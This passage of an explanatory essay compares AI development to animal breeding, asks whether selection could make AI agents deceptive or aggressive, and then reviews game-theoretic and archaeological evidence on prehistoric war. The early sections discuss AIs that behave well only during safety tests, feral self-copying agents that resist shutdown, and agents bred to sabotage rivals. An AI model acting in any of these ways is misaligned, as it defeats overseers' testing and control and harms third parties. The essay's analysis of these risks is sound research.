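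Another dispute is whether breeding for intelligence weakens control, as Müller and colleagues fear. Boudry points to chess computers, which after decades of improvement play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. This is good evidence that skill can grow without any urge to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, and Boudry and Friederich note that it has no information about what it is or how people trained it. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build AIs that have this information. Chess programs are poor evidence about how controllable those AIs would be.

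The reply in PNAS emphasized hidden traits more, because breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this limit probably exists and carries some risk, but says it also applied to nearly all animal breeding. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. The method did sometimes go wrong, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Unlike potatoes, however, AI agents might recognize when they are being tested.

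Boudry and Friederich discuss an AI that hides its selfish motives to survive selection. They object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. On a Darwinian account, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish and deceptive each generation without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry thinks developers do select against deception, because they retrain models that deceive people. He also argues that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, since its future spread does not depend on whether the deception works.

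That last claim is doubtful if developers keep the versions that pass safety tests, because a version that behaves well only during tests would leave more successors than one that misbehaves openly. It would not need any wish to survive, just as a moth with deceptive wing markings, Boudry's own example, does not know it is deceiving anything. The objection about circularity is stronger, but it applies only to the claim that selection created the selfishness. A trait that tests miss can spread whatever its origin, even if it came from human writing.

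The two sides also disagree about a system that evolves coding agents, described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). The system keeps an archive of agents, picks some as parents and has them modify their own code to produce new agents. It then tests the new agents and discards those that fall short. Because the agents get better at coding, they may also get better at improving themselves. Müller and colleagues see this as a step toward the ecosystem scenario. Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the two sets of coding problems that largely determine which agents reproduce. The paper also reports that the agents cannot change how the system picks parents or maintains the archive, which supports Boudry's view. It leaves that change for future work.

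According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives them more control over variation, but they remain under breeder selection as long as people set the test of success and control the copying. In Tierra, which Müller and colleagues cite as an example of ecosystem evolution, people did neither. Programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them, although the researchers kept the system in a sandbox.

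Rana and Singh suggest checking five properties instead of relying on the two labels. They ask whether a system can create new copies by itself, whether changes to its prompts, memories or code persist, how it produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what it can reach, such as browsers or cloud servers. They count benchmarks as a form of selection, so the Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has persistent changes, variation and selection. How far it is from wild evolution then depends mainly on who controls the copying and what the agents can reach.

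### If people lose control of copying

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while people control how AIs reproduce. If AIs copied themselves and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect some to seek dominance and aggressively resist shutdown. They borrow an extreme example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier by shutting millions of robots inside a walled park to fight for control of a factory. The winners use the factory to make more robots like themselves.

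Boudry thinks AIs will plausibly go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won for good. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Müller and colleagues want regulators to act immediately, so they disagree more about how close the danger is than about whether it is real. Boudry also expects people to use docile AIs to hunt down the feral ones. These docile AIs would have to obey their owners and be very good at attacking other agents.

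### When the buyer wants a fighter

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeders selected some pit bull terriers and rottweilers for aggression toward other animals or toward strangers. They add that an army could breed AIs for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction, and they warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". Whether domesticated animals or AIs are aggressive therefore depends on their breeders.

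Boudry argues that even hostile governments would not want selfish AIs. They might want killer robots, but not ones that would kill their makers for getting in the way. This is a good reason to doubt that buyers will choose agents that turn on them, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will choose agents that attack other people's agents. An agent with no interests of its own can still harm a rival for its owner's benefit. The domestication argument therefore answers Hendrycks, who fears that AIs will turn on people, better than it answers Hammond and colleagues, who worry about conflict among AIs.

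An obedient agent that attacks on its owner's orders should stop when the owner cancels them. If owners instead keep copying whichever agents beat their rivals, the agents could acquire a tendency to attack that shows up even in jobs where nobody wants it.

Boudry and Friederich cite the history of aviation in response to worries about market competition. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers prefer safe airlines and regulators demand safety. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures that the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed. But airline passengers are choosing their own safety, whereas a company that buys a negotiating agent has less reason to care what the agent does to a competitor. Nuclear power, their other example, is a closer comparison, since an accident can harm people who never chose the supplier. Boudry attributes much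 of its safety record to public fear of radiation, which led to strict regulation.

Companies could end up with aggressive agents that none of them wanted. Suppose two companies each choose between a restrained agent and one that sabotages the other company's work. If both choose restraint, each earns 5. If only one chooses a saboteur, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. If both choose saboteurs, each earns 2. A company earns more with a saboteur whatever the other does, so both choose one and end up with 2 instead of 5. This is still breeder selection, because each company has complete control over its own agent.

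Penalties can change the outcome. If the average penalty for an act of sabotage is more than 3, restraint is the better choice whatever the other company does. If it is between 1 and 3, sabotage is better only against a restrained rival, so both can persist, as in the Hawk-Dove game. The average depends on how often someone traces sabotage to the company responsible. If this happens only one time in ten, the fine has to exceed 30 for restraint to be better in every case.

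## The view that groups fight when fighting pays

The two companies that chose saboteurs did so because they stood to gain from sabotage, not because they had a taste for conflict. Many evolutionary anthropologists explain human war similarly, as a strategy that people use or avoid depending on what they could gain or lose. On this view, neither war nor peace is the natural state of human groups.

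In *The evolutionary anthropology of war*, Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham reject the idea of a single "instinct" for war, but they still trace war to evolved tendencies such as xenophobia and parochial altruism, which combines generosity toward one's own group with hostility toward others. They describe these tendencies as sensitive to ecological conditions. In his work on peace, Glowacki similarly concludes that early humans weighed what they stood to gain and lose, and could attack their neighbors or cooperate with them depending on the situation. The same person might therefore trade with one group and raid another without any change in disposition.

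### Who gains from a raid

In small-scale societies, one or two men usually organize a raid by persuading others to join them, sometimes without the rest of their group knowing. Nobody can order men to join, and the raiders return to ordinary life within hours or days. Because they choose the time and place, they can wait until a victim is fetching water or leaving the village in the morning. This makes raiding very safe for the attackers. Among the Waorani of South America, nobody could remember a victim killing or even seriously injuring a raider.

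Chimpanzees also attack when the odds heavily favor them, with about eight attackers to each victim. *Intergroup aggression in chimpanzees and war in nomadic hunter-gatherers* considers the idea that humans are just as reluctant as chimpanzees to take risks in a fight. On that account, people who sacrifice themselves in war do so because of their culture's rewards, punishments and coercion. A society could then be very violent even if its members were cautious fighters.

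The rewards of a raid go mostly to the raiders. They may gain status, livestock or captives, avenge a relative, or enjoy the excitement. During fieldwork among East African herders, Glowacki found that raiders hid their plans from people who might stop them. They also tried to keep the raiding party small, partly so that each man would get a larger share of the spoils.

Raiders share most of the harmful consequences of a raid with the rest of their group. The victims' relatives rarely know exactly who the attackers were, so they take revenge on anyone from the attackers' group. A raider is therefore hardly more likely to die than a neighbor who stayed at home. Fear of attack also reduces trade and keeps people away from good land. One settlement near Glowacki's own abandoned its sorghum shortly before the harvest because people expected a large raid.

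Suppose a man who starts a raid gains 5 from it, while each of the 500 people in his group, including him, loses 0.1 on average. His net gain is 4.9, but the group's net loss is 45. If 60 men do the same, each gains 5 from his own raid but loses 6 from all the raids together. Glowacki compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of situation that left both companies with saboteurs and lower earnings. He accepts that other games may fit some conflicts better.

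### Why peace needs nearly everyone

A single attack can start a cycle of revenge, so peace depends on restraint by nearly everyone who could attack. Imagine a group with 100 young men, each of whom has a 1% chance of starting a raid in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them starts one is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one raid is about 63% in a year and 95% over three years. To bring the yearly risk below 10%, each man's chance would have to fall to about 0.1%.

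A typical man in this example starts a raid once in a hundred years, yet his group will probably raid someone this year. Frequent raiding is therefore weak evidence that most members of a group are aggressive. *Intergroup conflict*, a review of research on many species, describes "impact individuals" who are pivotal in starting and escalating fights. They may gain more than others from conflict, face less risk or be bolder.

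The 63% figure may be too high for real groups. A man who wants to raid needs companions, and Glowacki learned of several raiding parties that fell apart because too few men joined. The men also probably don't decide independently. An insult that angers one man may anger many, so raids would cluster in certain years. Copies of one AI model could be an extreme case. If 100 copies always reacted identically, and each had a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, all 100 would attack in the same year, about once a century.

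It can take little for peaceful groups to start fighting, as happened in southwest Ethiopia in 2011. That August, two herding peoples, the Hamar and the Daasanach, grazed their livestock near each other, visited and traded, and held rituals to confirm their peace. By early September they were arguing over who owned the land. On September 17, a Daasanach man shot and killed a Hamar man at a watering hole where both groups had brought their cattle. The groups separated their herds, and a week later five Hamar youths killed a young Daasanach herder in revenge.

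Imada and Mifune, in *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, object that Glowacki's game offers only cooperation and attack, although people can also leave the other group alone. They cite experiments in which two players can each strike first or do nothing until the game ends. When experimenters divided people into arbitrary groups, players were no more likely to strike a member of the other group than a member of their own. In another game, players could act selfishly, help their own group, or help it in a way that also harmed the other group, and they strongly preferred to help without harming.

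The results sometimes differed when the groups were real nationalities. Japanese players were more likely to strike first against Americans or Chinese than against other Japanese, and Chinese players showed a similar pattern toward Japanese and Americans, but American players showed no such pattern. Imada and Mifune therefore accept that aggression can prevail between some groups, but they think Glowacki overestimates how often people will start fights when no social structure restrains them.

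Glowacki replies that doing nothing leads to avoidance, which is neither war nor peace. He adds that people are too curious and impulsive to avoid their neighbors for long, and he doubts that we can learn much about real encounters from games with small sums and anonymous partners. This does not fully answer the objection, because a model that leaves out a popular option can still make war look more likely than it is. But the experiments are a poor test of the argument about raids, because they mainly show how people behave on average, and an unusually aggressive 1% would hardly affect that average. Also, if people strike both groups equally often, it doesn't follow that they rarely strike either one.

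### Leaders who do not bear the costs

People who stay at home can also profit from war. In some East African herding societies, older men receive a share of the livestock that raiders capture, which gives them a reason to urge young men to fight. Glowacki knew an elder whom aid organizations regarded as an advocate of peace. Several times, soon after returning from a peace meeting, this man called for aggression against neighboring groups. He eventually died leading a raid.

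*Exploitative leaders incite intergroup warfare in a social mammal* (Johnstone, Cant and colleagues, 2020) extends the Hawk-Dove game to groups in which a few members can start a fight that involves everyone. When the benefits and harms of fighting are unequal across members, severe violence can evolve even though it leaves the population worse off on average. The paper tests the model on banded mongooses in Uganda. Females start the battles and mate with enemy males during the fighting, and males suffer most of the harm. The University of Exeter's *Female mongooses start battles for chance to mate* explains that mongooses rarely leave the group they were born in, so females have to look outside it for unrelated mates.

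*The evolution of democratic peace in animal societies* (Hunt, Patel and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this effect. If leaders have full control, a group plays hawk with a probability equal to the leaders' share of the prize divided by their share of the cost of defeat. In the earlier Hawk-Dove example, with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the stable share of hawks was 40%. If leaders receive an average share of the prize but bear only half the average cost, the ratio becomes 4 to 5, so groups play hawk 80% of the time.

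Fights then break out in 64% of encounters instead of 16%, and the average payoff falls from 1.2 to −1.2. Even the leaders do worse, averaging 0.4 instead of the 1.6 they would get if all groups had kept to 40%. But a leader who backed down alone would gain nothing.

Giving followers a say reduces aggression in this model if leaders benefit more from fighting than followers do. In Hunt and colleagues' main example, leaders make up 30% of each group, and they gain modestly more and lose modestly less from fighting than followers do. Groups play hawk about 66% of the time when leaders are in control and about 44% when followers are. Followers get their way completely once each has slightly more than half as much influence as a leader. But if leading makes fighting worse for leaders than for followers, the followers favor war, and sharing the decision makes the group more aggressive.

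Followers may also refuse to fight hard. In *Leaders of war*, Sankey, Hunt and colleagues simulated 200 groups, each starting with one leader and 19 followers. The leader alone decided whether to play hawk or dove, but every member's fighting effort could evolve, and those who put in more effort were more likely to die. Followers put in less effort when groups were large, when members often moved between groups, or when defeat was very damaging. Leaders then fought harder themselves and chose to fight less often. When followers fought hard, leaders became more hawkish and, under many conditions, left the fighting to them.

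Leaders of larger human groups tend to contribute less to the fighting, whereas leaders in the simulation contributed more. Sankey and colleagues suggest that human leaders can punish reluctant followers or persuade them to fight. The model is still a reason to worry about docile AI agents. An agent that always fights when its owner tells it to is like a follower who never holds back, and such followers make war more attractive to whoever gives the orders.

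### Why bargaining can fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two rational sides would fight even if both bore the full costs of war, though he thinks leaders who escape those costs are very important in practice. Fighting is wasteful, so both sides would be better off agreeing to a similar outcome beforehand. The lack of a higher authority to prevent fighting does not explain why they fail to make such a deal.

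Suppose that two sides want a prize worth 100, that the winner of a fight takes all of it, and that fighting costs each side 10. If both believe the odds are even, each expects to get 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so any split that gives each side more than 40 is better for both. But if each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting and demands at least that much, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Higher costs would make a deal possible again. If fighting cost each side 25, both would accept 45.

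Two rational sides with the same information should agree on the odds, so any disagreement must come from private information, such as secret plans or knowledge of how well one's own troops fight. The sides could in principle share this information and settle, but Fearon argues that they often cannot because each has an incentive to mislead the other for a better deal.

Uncertainty about the other side's costs has a similar effect. Suppose both sides agree that the odds are even and that fighting would cost the first side 10. The first side does not know whether fighting would cost its rival 10 or 30, but thinks there is a 70% chance of 30. The rival will accept a demand for 60 in either case, but will accept a demand for 80 only if its costs are 30. Demanding 80 therefore gives the first side a 70% chance of 80 and a 30% chance of a fight worth 40, for an average of 68. A rational first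 side makes that demand and accepts a 30% risk of war. A rival with low costs cannot remove this risk by announcing them, because a rival with high costs would say the same thing.

Fearon finds this pattern in the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own army's recent improvements. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's troops. Costly actions such as mobilizing an army are more convincing than words, but they can make war more likely.

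Even with perfect information, the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose the odds are even today, but one side will have a 90% chance of winning next year. The declining side can get 40 by fighting now. If it waits, it can expect at most 20 from a bargain next year, because its rival will prefer fighting to giving up more. The rising side would promise it 45 to prevent a war today, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. The declining side therefore attacks, although both sides would prefer the promised deal if it were binding.

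Some prizes are also hard to divide. AI Safety Book's *Conflict* lists this among the factors that could lead AI agents to fight instead of negotiating. Fearon is less convinced that it explains many wars, because one side can usually pay the other for the prize, or the two can take turns holding it or draw lots. Mafia dons, for example, appear to have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, so it may bring back the problem of keeping promises.

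### Why intelligence alone may not prevent conflict

More intelligent agents should be better at finding deals, but they can still face these obstacles. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies the same reasoning to AGIs, hypothetical AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better. Such systems might have solutions that people lack, such as letting each other inspect copies of themselves to check their intentions, or jointly building a successor to carry out their agreement.

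Clifton gives several reasons why this might not be enough. AI systems could be able to start destructive conflicts before they can reliably inspect one another. An agent that took the time to make itself more transparent might fall behind its rivals. Some agents might be so complex that others could find out how willing they are to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations.

Binding commitments also create a new danger. If two agents are dividing the prize of 100 and each expects the other to settle for 40, each may irrevocably commit to fight unless it gets 60. Both then have to fight. Agents could reduce this risk by agreeing on a fallback procedure for clashing commitments. But Clifton warns that a partial improvement in agents' ability to commit could make matters worse, because agents whose threats are more credible may make more threats.

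Dispositions also affect whether agents can reach a deal. Suppose two agents with even odds and fighting costs of 10 each are competing for a prize worth 100. Both are spiteful, and each counts every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit to itself. Fighting seems less wasteful to them because it also hurts the rival. Each demands at least 46.7 instead of 40, so far fewer splits are acceptable to both. They can still settle if they agree on the odds, but a smaller disagreement is enough to cause a fight. If each thinks it has a 55% chance of winning, agents without spite would accept 45 and could make a deal, while the spiteful agents would each demand about 52 and would fight.

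## How old and how common war is among small-scale societies

If competition alone made groups warlike, neighboring human groups that wanted the same land or food should nearly always have fought. If groups fight only when they gain more than they lose by it, war should be common in some places and rare in others. Anthropologists and archaeologists have argued for decades about which pattern fits the past. Some think war was already common among the hunter-gatherers of the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 11,700 years ago. Others think it was absent or very rare until some groups settled down and grew larger, mostly within the last 10,000 years.

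### Evidence for deep roots

In *War Before Civilization*, Keeley (1996) concluded that war probably caused between 7% and 40% of all deaths in prehistoric societies. He complained that postwar archaeologists had "pacified the past". He came to believe that his colleagues were biased against the possibility of prehistoric war after he twice failed to get funding to study fortifications around early farming villages in Belgium. Ferguson's critical review of the evidence, *Pinker's List* (2013), traces many later claims about war to a graph in Keeley's book that shows the share of deaths from war in nine archaeological cases.

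The economist Samuel Bowles made a more systematic estimate in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009). He examined 34 sources and found 14 of them unrepresentative, unreliable or inadequate, though he could re-estimate the figures for three of those. He also excluded skeletal evidence from sites with fewer than ten individuals. This left 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic estimates, and in both sets war accounted for an average of 14% of deaths. But the archaeological figures range from 0% at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a cemetery in Nubia, and a few very violent sites raise the average. The median of the 15 figures he lists is 8%, although his summary gives it as 12%.

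Other researchers have counted societies instead of deaths. *Intergroup aggression in chimpanzees and war in nomadic hunter-gatherers*, by Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki, collects several of these counts. In 1978 the anthropologist Carol Ember found that 90% of 31 hunter-gatherer societies had war more often than "rarely or never". Three other surveys found war in 78% to 92% of hunter-gatherer societies, but a fifth survey found it absent or rare in 73% of 22 societies. These counts do not measure how many people died, because a society that raids its neighbors every few years counts the same as one that loses a quarter of its men.

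Wrangham and Glowacki suspected that many of these surveys included the wrong societies. Hunter-gatherers who live among farmers may be too weak to fight them, so they are poor evidence about a world in which everyone hunted and gathered. The researchers therefore looked only at nomadic hunter-gatherers whose neighbors were also nomadic hunter-gatherers. They found usable records for six regions: the Andaman Islands, Australia, Tasmania, Tierra del Fuego, western Alaska, and Canada with the Great Lakes. Every region had reports of killings between societies, fear of strangers, or borderlands that people avoided. West of Lake Superior, the Chippewa and the Sioux left a strip of land about 200 miles wide largely unused between them.

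This is good evidence that violence between such societies was widespread, but weaker evidence of how often they fought, because it consists mostly of short passages from ethnographies and travelers' reports. Some of those passages also describe disturbed conditions. One source on Tasmania blames the wars there on trespass, but much of the trespass happened because white settlers were taking land. Hostility was not always constant either. Eskimo and Athapascan speakers in western Alaska often intermarried, and some Australian societies formed alliances.

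### Evidence for a late origin

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Steven Pinker combined figures from Keeley and Bowles into a list of 21 prehistoric cases and calculated that war caused an average of 15% of deaths. Ferguson went back to the reports on each site and rejected seven of the cases. One of the seven, Gobero, has no violent deaths. Another, a cemetery in Nubia, has only one likely victim, and a single killing need not be an act of war. Ferguson also checked two reported victims of violence at Calumnata in Algeria. The original report concluded that one had probably hit their head on something like a jagged rock.

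Ferguson accepts that several people died violently at each of the remaining sites, but argues that the list is a selection of unusually bloody cases. He asks why Bowles included Gobero, where archaeologists found no sign of violent death among some 200 people, but left out other peaceful sites. Bowles acknowledges that researchers may find violent deaths more interesting to study and publish than their absence.

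The archaeologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli tried to avoid this problem by counting all the human remains older than 10,000 years that they could find in the scientific literature. According to Scientific American's *New Study of Prehistoric Skeletons*, they found more than 2,900 skeletons from over 400 sites. Apart from those at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, only four skeletons showed signs of violence, and Haas and Piscitelli thought these looked more like homicides than war.

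Ferguson (2011), in *Born to Live*, finds a similar pattern around the world. Signs of war are missing from the earlier periods, even where enough material survives to show them. They first become well established about 10,000 years ago and then spread at different times in different regions. In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, he points to a later study that attributed only about 2% of deaths in early Old World and New World populations to killings of any kind, compared with the usual figure of 15% to 25%.

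Evidence from more recent hunter-gatherers can also support this view. To avoid choosing examples that suited them, Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, used other researchers' ratings to identify the 21 mobile forager societies in a standard sample of the world's cultures. They read the earliest high-quality ethnographies of each society and recorded every lethal event, 148 in all. The Tiwi of northern Australia accounted for 69 of these, so the table shows them separately.

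| Type of lethal event | Tiwi | Other 20 societies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal dispute or revenge on a particular killer | 24 | 50 |
| Feud between families | 0 | 6 |
| Execution within the group | 0 | 3 |
| Execution of outsiders | 4 | 3 |
| Dispute between groups | 38 | 12 |
| Accident | 3 | 3 |
| Cannibalism during starvation | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 69 | 79 |

Disputes between groups account for a third of the 148 lethal events, but only 15% when the Tiwi are excluded. Just two events were about borders or resources. In ten of the 21 societies, Fry and Söderberg found no case in which two or more people killed someone together, and in three they found no lethal events. They conclude that most killings in these societies were homicides, a few were feuds and only a minority were war.

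The Copper Inuit had no wars because they were so remote, but they had 15 lethal events, more than any other society except the Tiwi. People in a society without war can therefore still kill one another fairly often. A society may also raid its neighbors despite having strong rules against killing its own members.

### What counts as war

Bowles replied on the day the study appeared in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (Bowles, 2013), arguing that the two studies measured different things. His had estimated the share of all deaths due to conflict between groups, while Fry and Söderberg had counted lethal events and sorted them by cause. Their method would make two societies look equally warlike if 30% of the killings in each were war deaths, even if killings were much more common in one. If 1,000 people die in each society, and 20 of those deaths are killings in the first and 400 in the second,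 war causes 0.6% of all deaths in the first and 12% in the second.

The Tiwi show how large this difference can be. They are by far the most violent people in Fry and Söderberg's sample, but Bowles estimates that war caused 10% of Tiwi deaths, below the average for his eight ethnographic cases. The number of recorded events also depends on how long ethnographers stayed and how far back people's memories went, so 69 killings in one society and four in another can't be compared as rates.

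The two sides also define war differently. Bowles counts any attack in which members of one group act together to harm someone in another, whatever their motive, because he thinks motive makes no difference to evolution. Fry and Söderberg do consider motive, so they count it as personal revenge when a murdered man's relatives kill the murderer. Bowles compares such killings to those by city gangs, whose members often fight over personal insults but still kill as a group. If feuds and executions of outsiders counted as war, the share of lethal events due to war in the 20 other societies would rise from 15% to 27%. Some of the revenge killings might qualify too.

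But motives do matter to whether groups are hostile to each other as groups. A man who helps a friend kill the lover of the friend's wife may have nothing against the lover's people. Intergroup violence, as defined here, requires that the victims suffer because of their group membership, so Fry and Söderberg are right to exclude such a killing. By the same definition, they would be wrong to exclude a revenge attack on any convenient relative or neighbor of a murderer.

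Researchers disagree about war among the Andaman Islanders partly because they define war differently and partly because the records are incomplete. Wrangham and Glowacki note that Fry once described the islanders as having no war because they did not fight on a large scale. Yet the Jarawa and the Bea, two Andamanese societies, attacked each other on sight in the nineteenth century. Thirteen recorded attacks killed six people and wounded five. Fry and Söderberg list only two lethal events for the islands, neither between societies. Bowles objects that an ethnography they cite describes Jarawa attacks that killed four members of other Andamanese societies between 1872 and 1902. If researchers can get such different counts from a well-known source, the figures for more obscure peoples are probably no better.

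### Jebel Sahaba, Nataruk and the Neolithic graves

Jebel Sahaba, the cemetery to which Bowles assigned a figure of 46%, is the best candidate for war in the Pleistocene. Fred Wendorf, who described the site in 1968, reported stone pieces in or close to 24 of the 59 skeletons. Ferguson accepts it as evidence of war but thinks 24 victims is too many. Most of the stone pieces were plain chips and flakes that archaeologists normally treat as toolmaking waste, and some lay inside skulls that had no entry wound. The bone specialist Robert Jurmain counted only four violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons, or 9.8%. With this figure instead of 46%, the average of Bowles's 15 archaeological estimates would fall from about 14% to 11%.

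The dead at Jebel Sahaba may also have been unusual. A similar cemetery just across the Nile contains 39 skeletons and only one likely victim of violence, so Wendorf suggested that people used Jebel Sahaba specially for those who had died violently. Even with his count of 24 victims at Jebel Sahaba, likely victims would make up about 26% of the dead in the two cemeteries together.

Ferguson thought the cemetery might be thousands of years younger than Wendorf believed, but later work, including a 2021 re-study, has made this unlikely. *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* (Mole, Sealy and colleagues, 2024) gives its age as at least 13,400 years and reports that the skeletons have both healed injuries and injuries from around the time of death. Some of these people had therefore survived earlier harm, which fits repeated fighting better than a single massacre. A skeleton from Wadi Kubbaniya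 in Egypt, about 20,000 years old, also has both kinds of injury, but we cannot tell from one skeleton whether the attackers came from another group.

At Nataruk, near Lake Turkana in Kenya, researchers found the remains of a small group of foragers who lived about 10,000 years ago. They interpreted the injuries as evidence that another group had deliberately killed the foragers. Christopher Stojanowski and colleagues disagree about some of the skulls, which they think were damaged after burial, for example by pressure from the soil, rather than by blows.

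Mole and colleagues explain how specialists try to tell whether a bone broke when it was fresh or dry. Fresh bone usually breaks with smooth, evenly colored edges, often at a slant. Dry bone is brittle and tends to shatter, leaving rough, unevenly colored edges. But bone can stay moist long after death, so a break that looks fresh may have happened after the person died. This objection applies to only some of the injuries at Nataruk, so it makes a massacre less certain but does not rule one out.

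There is much less doubt about early farmers. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) reports data on 2,363 individuals from the Neolithic, when farming spread across Europe. The share with head injuries ranged from 7.4% in France to 16.9% in Denmark, and the average of the six regional figures was about 11%. Most of the injured had survived, since unhealed injuries appeared in only about 3%. Fibiger and colleagues suspect most nonlethal injuries came from fights within communities and most lethal ones from fights between them.

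Mass graves show that some of the first farmers in central Europe were massacred shortly before 5000 BC. At Talheim and Schöneck-Kilianstädten in Germany and Asparn/Schletz in Austria, attackers killed men, women and children and may have wiped out whole settlements. Few of the dead at any of the three sites are young women, so the attackers probably took young women captive. These massacres seem to cluster at the end of this farming culture's long history. Archaeologists know of about 3,000 individuals from the culture, and few of those in ordinary graves have lethal injuries. No comparable mass graves are known from Neolithic Britain or Scandinavia.

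Violence also seems to have been more common among these farmers than among the hunter-gatherers who came before them. A survey of Mesolithic remains, from just before farming, found 46 skull injuries among an estimated 2,000 individuals, or 2.3%. The true figure must be higher, because many of those individuals had no surviving skull. But Fibiger and colleagues think the increase is real, since injury rates are still high in places such as Britain, where Neolithic bones are as fragmentary as Mesolithic ones. The Neolithic graves are strong evidence that war can be very destructive without states or professional soldiers, but they add little to the case that war has deep roots.

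### Missing wounds and unusual foragers

According to Mole and colleagues, only 68% of people killed in present-day assaults have skeletal injuries. Bowles cites records of arrow wounds treated by nineteenth-century US Army surgeons, in which fewer than a third of the arrows hit bone. Bones that do show injuries are often lost. One museum collection in California holds the remains of 2,185 prehistoric people but only 12,044 of their bones, or between five and six per person, not counting hands and feet.

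This makes small cemeteries with no signs of violence hard to interpret. If arrows killed 10% of a population, with one wound per victim, and a third of the wounds marked bone, a cemetery of 20 complete skeletons would have about a 51% chance of showing no arrow wounds. For 200 complete skeletons, the chance would be about 0.1%. The 200 burials at Gobero are therefore much better evidence of low violence than a small cemetery could be, though incomplete skeletons would weaken that evidence.

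The same reasoning applies to Haas and Piscitelli's survey, so the strength of their evidence depends heavily on how complete the skeletons were. If arrows or spears had killed 10% of the people they counted, about 97 of 2,900 complete skeletons should have marks. If only one bone in ten survived, the expected number falls to about ten. The four they found, leaving out Jebel Sahaba, would still be low, but not low enough to show that Pleistocene life was peaceful.

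The record is also short. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, but skeletons from before about 15,000 years ago are scarce. Researchers have looked for other signs of violence, such as cannibalism, which may go back 780,000 years or more in Spain. But as *War Before History* (2008) points out, starving people may eat their dead, and some peoples do so as part of a funeral. The anthropologist Paul Roscoe, who reviewed *Violence Before Agriculture*, a recent attempt to estimate killing rates before farming, calls the data on war deaths "exceptionally fragile".

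Ethnographers can observe far more, but states and colonists had already affected the foragers they met. Bowles notes that every society in Fry and Söderberg's sample was at least formally under the authority of a state, which would have tried to stop fighting between groups. In northern Alaska, the Iñupiat fought one another very often before the state took control. This suggests that the sample makes foragers look too peaceful. But Ferguson argues that colonial intrusion intensified indigenous warfare in many parts of the world, which would make foragers look too violent. Ethnographic records may therefore understate earlier violence among some peoples and overstate it among others.

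Contact with farmers and herders creates a similar problem. Fry and Söderberg found no lethal events in three societies. Wrangham and Glowacki exclude two of these, the Mbuti and the Semang, because they live beside farmers or herders and have no other foragers as neighbors. In southern Africa, by contrast, such contact may have made violence worse. Mole and colleagues report that most skeletons with signs of violence there date from around the time herding arrived. They also examined the skulls of three children who died near Ladismith in the fifteenth century, probably from blows with a metal-tipped spear. The nearest metalworkers lived about 500 kilometers away.

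Fry and Söderberg object that Bowles counted killings of indigenous people by armed ranchers and settlers as war deaths. He replies that only two of his 23 estimates include deaths in conflicts with people who were not hunter-gatherers. Without those two, his average for ethnographic cases falls from 14% to 11%, and his overall average from 14% to 13%.

The choice between mobile and settled societies makes a bigger difference. Fry had earlier found that 62% of mobile forager societies did not make war, but that all foragers with horses or complex, unequal societies did. Fry and Söderberg left out this second group because they thought class distinctions arose only within the last 12,500 years. Bowles disagrees, citing signs of hierarchy from 26,000 years ago and arguing that many Pleistocene people settled along rich coasts and rivers. If he is right, a sample of mobile bands will underestimate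 how much war there was. Both sides could therefore accept the same figures for mobile and settled foragers and still disagree about how common war was in the Pleistocene, because they have different views of how most people lived then.

### How much the level of war varied

Neither side has shown what was normal for most of human history. War between groups is older than farming, at least in the Nile valley, and recent foragers fought their neighbors in many parts of the world. But Our World in Data's *Data review* stresses that levels of violence differed widely among prehistoric and non-state societies, so a single average such as 14% leaves out most of what researchers have found.

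A low figure does not prove that a society was peaceful, either, since the people of Gobero may have had few neighbors to fight. Wrangham and Glowacki argue that humans evolved a tendency to kill outsiders when it is safe, but they also write that peaceful foragers "remind us that warfare is not inevitable".

The share of deaths caused by war could differ greatly even between neighboring peoples. Three of the hunter-gatherer societies Bowles studied lived within about 600 kilometers of one another in northern Australia. War caused about 21% of deaths among the Murngin, 10% among the Tiwi and 4% among the Anbara. Some of this difference may be due to timing, since the Murngin figure covers 1910 to 1930 and the Anbara figure covers 1940 to 1960, when outside authorities may have had more control. But the Tiwi figure is the oldest, covering 1893 to 1903, and it is only about half the Murngin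 figure.

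## Which conditions predict violence between groups

Several research teams have compared many places or periods to try to explain why levels of war differ so much, even between neighboring peoples. Most assume that people fight when they expect to gain from it, and look for the conditions that make this likely.

### Ten thousand years in the Andes

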